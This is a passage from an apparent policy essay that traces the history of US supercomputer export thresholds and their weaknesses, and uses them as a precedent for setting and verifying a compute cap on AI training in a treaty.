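| 1991 | 195 | Slightly faster than the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Workstations had reached the old limit |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Uncontrollable machines had reached 4,000 to 5,000 by mid-1995 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Clusters of ordinary computers had reached about 70,000 |
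| August 2000 | 28,000 | The industry expected a common server of 26,000 within months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton favoured ending the controls for lack of a meaningful measure |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The industry expected 32-processor servers of nearly this speed |

The limit grew almost a thousandfold in eight years, doubling about every ten months. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, around the level that required a licence for export to China in 1996.

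Clusters weakened the limits more than any single machine did. The rules applied to individual computers, so a buyer could get around them by linking many small, unrestricted ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an audit by Congress's watchdog, called the system ineffective for this reason. Clusters built from off-the-shelf parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president had just set. According to an analysis from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, ignoring them created "a false sense of security". Still, clusters weren't perfect substitutes for single powerful machines. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because its owners had to schedule and manage the work by hand.

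The auditors were just as critical of how the government chose its numbers. For the increase to 28,000, the president's report covered only 22 of the 172 military uses known to run on computers up to that speed. For the increase to 190,000, it said that ten named companies would soon make 32-processor servers widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the auditors contacted all ten and found only one making them. The prediction had come from the computer industry, whose lobby had asked for the change, and the Commerce Department hadn't done its own study of foreign suppliers. The law also never defined "widely available" or "controllable".

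The test that Goodman and colleagues designed requires both U and R. The government kept revising its estimate of U, which it could take from manufacturers' plans, but made little effort to establish R. As a result, the threshold came to follow the market and became a less and less reliable indicator of danger.

### The new measure of 2006

By 2001 the auditors, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and a Washington think tank had all called for an end to MTOPS. The think tank doubted that any single measure could replace it. MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and gave little weight to memory or the connections between processors, which often determine whether a machine suits a job.

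The United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed on a replacement in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American law. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had considered counting processors or including memory and connection speed. It rejected these options because they were hard to define or required more of the manufacturers' secrets. The new measure counts only calculations on long, 64-bit numbers and weights them by type of machine:

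adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, were typical of expensive, purpose-built supercomputers. The weights made the rule stricter for those machines and looser for clusters of ordinary computers. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, which a vector machine reached at 0.83 trillion actual operations a second and an ordinary cluster reached at 2.5 trillion. The bureau acknowledged that it had considered the clusters China already had.

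The new formula was easier to calculate, but it didn't settle where the limit should be. According to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), officials couldn't document how they had arrived at 0.75. Under that limit, 28 of 29 computers that had needed a licence since 2002 would no longer need one. The Defense Department replied that listing every military use was impractical because there were so many and they changed so fast. In 2009, the Wassenaar states agreed to raise the new limit as well.

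The new measure would be a poor basis for an AI treaty. It left out operations on short numbers because in 2006 they inflated the ratings of cheap processors, but AI developers now train models mostly with short numbers. An H100 performs only about a fifteenth as many 64-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. An AI treaty needs a way to change its unit of measurement as well as its limit, because the kind of arithmetic that matters can change within a couple of decades.

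The same bureau now restricts AI chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) lists AI among the uses that create national security concerns. The 2022 version of these controls covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China. The 2023 version dropped connection speed from the test. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes the same cycle, in which fixed thresholds go out of date and officials rewrite them, and mentions a sliding scale as one alternative.

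### Applying the test to a training cap

The supercomputer test works for a training cap if total compute replaces computing speed. U becomes the most compute anyone could use without the verifier noticing, and R becomes the least compute that produces the feared capability.

If the verifier reliably finds only sites with more than 10,000 H100s, U is more than 10²⁶ operations a year, over a hundred times MIRI's cap, and the cap fails the test. Export officials in the 1990s could not lower U, because dozens of companies were selling processors by the million. The parties to a treaty could lower it by tracking AI chips from the factory. If no one could hide more than sixteen H100s, U would be about 2 × 10²³ operations a year. Chip tracking is therefore the most important part of MIRI's draft, because the number in the training cap means little without it.

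R is harder to estimate than U. Goodman and colleagues could interview people who had already designed aircraft and warheads, but nobody has built the superintelligence that MIRI fears. If R were, for example, 10²⁵, it would be fifty times the lower value of U, and that margin would last about three and a half years if algorithms improved threefold a year. Drafters can measure whether a cap is enforceable without knowing whether it is low enough.

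Slow hardware also hinders AI training less than it hindered many military uses of supercomputers, which had deadlines. A computer that tracks missiles has to answer in seconds, so a machine a hundred times slower is useless. A training run has no such deadline, so a cheater can make up for a small cluster by running it longer, which is why MIRI's draft limits cluster size too.

The politics may be the most discouraging part of the precedent. Better hardware was a reason to raise the supercomputer limit, and the industry pressed for every increase. With a training cap, improvements in algorithms are a reason to lower the limit, and the companies would have even more to lose. The precedent therefore strengthens the case for a cap that falls by default.

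Export controls only denied computers to other countries and gave them no reason to cooperate. A compute treaty would have the advantage of offering each party the other's restraint in return for its own, as agreements did for the naval powers in 1922 and the superpowers in 1972. Daley doubts that the comparison fully holds. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that neither could win, whereas a country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to give it up. He therefore considers a weaker bargain, in which the United States and China declare and monitor training runs above a threshold but may still carry them out.
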